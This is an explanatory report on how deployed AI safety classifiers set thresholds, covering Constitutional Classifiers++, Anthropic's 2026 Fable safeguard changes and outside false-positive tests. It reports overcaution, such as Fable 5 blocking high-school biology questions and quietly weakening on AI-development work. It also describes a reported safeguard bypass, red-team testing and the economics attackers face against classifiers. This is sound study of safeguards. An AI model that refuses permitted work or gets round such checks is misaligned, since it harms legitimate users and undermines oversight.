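Repeated flags on an account are also much stronger evidence of an attacker than a single flag. Suppose the imaginary service's 50,000 accounts each send 20 requests a day. If false alarms were independent, only one or two harmless accounts a day would get three or more flags, while an account that sent 20 attacks would get about 18. In practice, false alarms cluster, because a novelist or a nurse may return to the same sensitive subject all day. A person should therefore read the flagged requests before suspending anyone. An attacker who tries only once a month doesn't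 accumulate flags this way, so stopping that attempt still depends on the judge.

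## How deployed systems have set and changed their thresholds

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag, so the threshold should too. A wrongly suspended customer loses far more than one who waits a moment while a second classifier checks a request. Anthropic combines automated classifiers with human review and uses the classifiers to inform several kinds of action, including changing how the model interprets a prompt.

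The table gives the best threshold for each of five responses to a flag on the imaginary service, when 0.1% of requests are attacks. It assumes that all five stop attacks equally well and that the second check in the first two rows is always right. The costs are illustrative.

| Response to a flag | Cost of one false alarm, in wrongful refusals | Best threshold | Catch rate | Harmless requests flagged per day |
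|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check by a second classifier | 0.01 | 1.60 | 99% | 55,000 |
| Human review | 0.1 | 2.17 | 97% | 14,900 |
| Answer from a weaker model | 0.2 | 2.35 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Refusal | 1 | 2.75 | 89.5% | 2,997 |
| Account suspension | 20 | 3.50 | 69% | 230 |

Answering with a weaker model, often called a fallback, protects the public only if that model can't help the attacker much. If it still let the attacker do half the damage, the best threshold for fallbacks would rise from 2.35 to 2.52, because each correct flag would prevent less harm. Suspending an account also stops its later attacks. The table leaves out this benefit, which would justify a suspension threshold somewhat below 3.50.

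### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, combines escalation with refusal. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute, so a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computing time.

In an early two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the second classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

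The final version's first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity as input, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges was therefore flagged.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025. The paper's own side-by-side comparison shows a smaller improvement, because the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic there. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The clearest gain was in computation, which fell to 3.5% of the last-generation system's. Hired testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, but one failure is too few to rule out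 a true rate as high as the older system's.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. The false-alarm rate therefore can't be much above 0.05%, but the figure doesn't show what share of the refused queries were real attacks.

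A threshold set this way doesn't change when the share of attacks changes, because WildChat is a fixed dataset. Ordinary conversations seldom involve weapons of mass destruction, so in practice the rule works much like a limit on the false-alarm rate.

Such a rule implies how many times worse a missed attack is than a wrongful refusal, and that ratio depends heavily on how rare attacks are. The imaginary judge flags 0.1% of harmless requests at a threshold of 3.09. That threshold is best at an attack share of 1% only if a missed attack is 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, at 0.1% only if it is 13 times as bad, and at one in a million only if it is about 12,800 times as bad. The rule may be reasonable for very rare and very harmful attacks, whose share is hard to estimate anyway. It also prevents anyone from moving the threshold by flooding the service with traffic. It would be a poor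 choice for a common type of abuse that comes in waves.

OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first is a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology, and the second uses more compute and runs only when necessary. A topic filter like this will escalate many harmless questions, which is acceptable as long as the second tier can clear them.

### The Fable safeguards

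Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable models several times in 2026. It doesn't publish its thresholds, so the third column is an interpretation of its descriptions.

| Date | Change | What moved | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with broad blocks on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Policy, classifier and threshold | The harm a missed attack could do |
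| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Classifier | A reported way past the safeguards |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Policy and classifier | Too many false alarms |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 allows some security work but has a wider margin for error | Policy, classifier and threshold | A more capable model |

None of the reasons is a measured change in the share of attacks. Anthropic said at launch that it expected attackers to be highly motivated because the model's abilities would be valuable to them, but that is a forecast of their motivation, not an estimate of their share of traffic.

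At launch, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered requests to Fable 5 that a classifier flagged. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries for Constitutional Classifiers++, because Fable's classifiers cover many more subjects and a session counts if any request in it triggers a fallback. If each session had five requests, as on the imaginary service, and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 1% of requests.

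The average also combines kinds of work with very different rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Under the expected-cost rule, a system should also block requests that are probably harmless if letting a harmful one through would do enough damage.

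In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and most of the safety margin is in this group. Clearly benign uses, such as debugging, are meant to pass, though some also fall within the margin.

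On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, since several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so one known bypass led to more false alarms for ordinary programmers, whether or not anyone was using it on a large scale.

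At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company accepted the false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training data, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now handles most everyday health questions itself, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

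In the announcement, Anthropic reports that fallbacks fell by 85%, but not whether the miss rate changed. It says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without a figure for misses, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better discrimination and how much from leniency. To cut false alarms by 85% with the threshold alone, the imaginary operator would have to raise it from 2.75 to 3.32, which would lower the catch rate from 89.5% to 75%. A better classifier could make the same cut without missing more attacks.

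**Fable 5.1.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes one change that reduces blocking and one that increases it. The new policy lets everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks the same work on compiled programs. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. It expected fewer false positives overall than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model, has. A wider margin can coincide with fewer false positives if the policy covers less or the classifier is more accurate.

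The system card also gives evidence for having a weaker model handle flagged work. The classifiers fired consistently in all the cybersecurity capability tests, so Opus 4.8 handled the work they flagged. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

**Vetted users.** Anthropic comes closest to using the attack share when it decides who gets looser safeguards. It offers versions with fewer restrictions to vetted security professionals and life scientists. It says that legitimate and harmful high-risk security work differ in context, including who is doing the work and with what authorization. Vetting lowers the probability that a given request is an attack. If vetted users of the imaginary service sent a tenth as many attacks per request, their best threshold would be 3.33 instead of 2.75. However, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus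 and Sonnet* says that users can't apply through the self-serve process to unlock prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware.

### Complaints and replies

Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) on launch day that it might block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the blocking of biology questions became a running joke, and reports that false alarms stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

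Another complaint was about safeguards that users couldn't see. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would quietly become less effective at some work on developing advanced AI models, without falling back to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that everyone except the leading laboratory should be able to use the top model for such work. Within days, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible.

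Telling users when a classifier has intervened is fairer to them and also helps the operator set the threshold. Users who don't know about the intervention can't report a false alarm, so the operator loses one of the easiest sources of labelled examples. Anthropic now asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says it uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. These reports reveal only false alarms, because attackers have no reason to report attacks that succeed. An operator who relied on them would therefore tend to make the safeguards too lenient.

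### Charging for blocked requests

By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for some of the requests it blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It applies when classifiers for biology, distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model) or frontier AI development block a request before the model produces any output. Requests blocked at that stage for cybersecurity are free. If a block comes partway through a reply, the user pays for the request and the text already produced, whatever the category.

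Charging makes attacks more expensive without changing the threshold. In the earlier example, attackers gained 92 from a success and lost 8 from a block, so they broke even at a catch rate of 92%. If a charge raised the loss from a block to 11, they would break even at 89.3%. The existing threshold of 2.75, which catches 89.5% of attacks, would then be enough to deter them.

The charge is small for a short request. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the three Chinese laboratories' campaigns described earlier. If every exchange had been a blocked 400-token request at this price, the total would have been about $64,000, which a well-funded laboratory could easily pay. The charge may do more to discourage people who use automated tools to try thousands of variations on an attack.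 Harmless users who submit a lot of material can also notice it, because a blocked request of 500,000 tokens would cost $5. Users with a fallback also pay for the weaker model's answer.

Charging makes each false alarm more costly, so it makes sense to limit the charge to categories where false alarms are rare. Anthropic's help page says these categories have the lowest false-positive rates, while its *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, refers to "low volumes of false positives". Neither description shows what fraction of the people charged had done nothing wrong. That depends on the precision of the flags, and on an ordinary day 77% of the imaginary judge's flags are wrong.

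In the biology category, Anthropic intends to block much professional work in virology and toxicology, so a legitimate researcher may have to pay for a block that the company counts as correct. According to the developer notice, beneficial research can trigger this category, and the list of charged categories may change as Anthropic measures its false positives.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a model can test it for false alarms. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions in June 2026, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

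| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. The sample is also too small to establish that the safeguards generally block high-school biology more often than virology. But the test does show that the biology safeguards blocked basic schoolwork, which the average of under 5% of sessions doesn't reveal. A test like this needs repeating after every update, because the company can change a classifier without changing the model's name.

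Confirming a very low false-alarm rate requires a much larger test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless requests that resemble normal use without a single one being flagged.

Companies and testers may not agree on what counts as a false positive. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless virology request isn't a false positive if the blocking policy covers virology. An operator could therefore widen the policy and report a lower false-positive rate while blocking more harmless requests.

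Misses are much harder for outsiders to measure. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on its own test of harmful cybersecurity requests, but this is a catch rate on examples the company already had. For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic had a language model grade real traffic from its monitoring probes. If the sample contained only traffic that the probes had flagged, it would have the verification bias described earlier and leave out anything the probes missed.

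Outside testing can find weaknesses but can't give a miss rate for live traffic, because the testers choose what to try. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task, but it reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy allowed the requests involved. Whether these requests count as misses depends on the policy as well as the classifier.

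Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. It may therefore be able to estimate the live miss rate by auditing passed traffic. It could publish how many passed requests it examined, how it chose them and how many were harmful, without revealing its thresholds. It would need a very large sample to estimate how often rare attacks get through. If reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen requests and found no attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 30 missed attacks per million requests.
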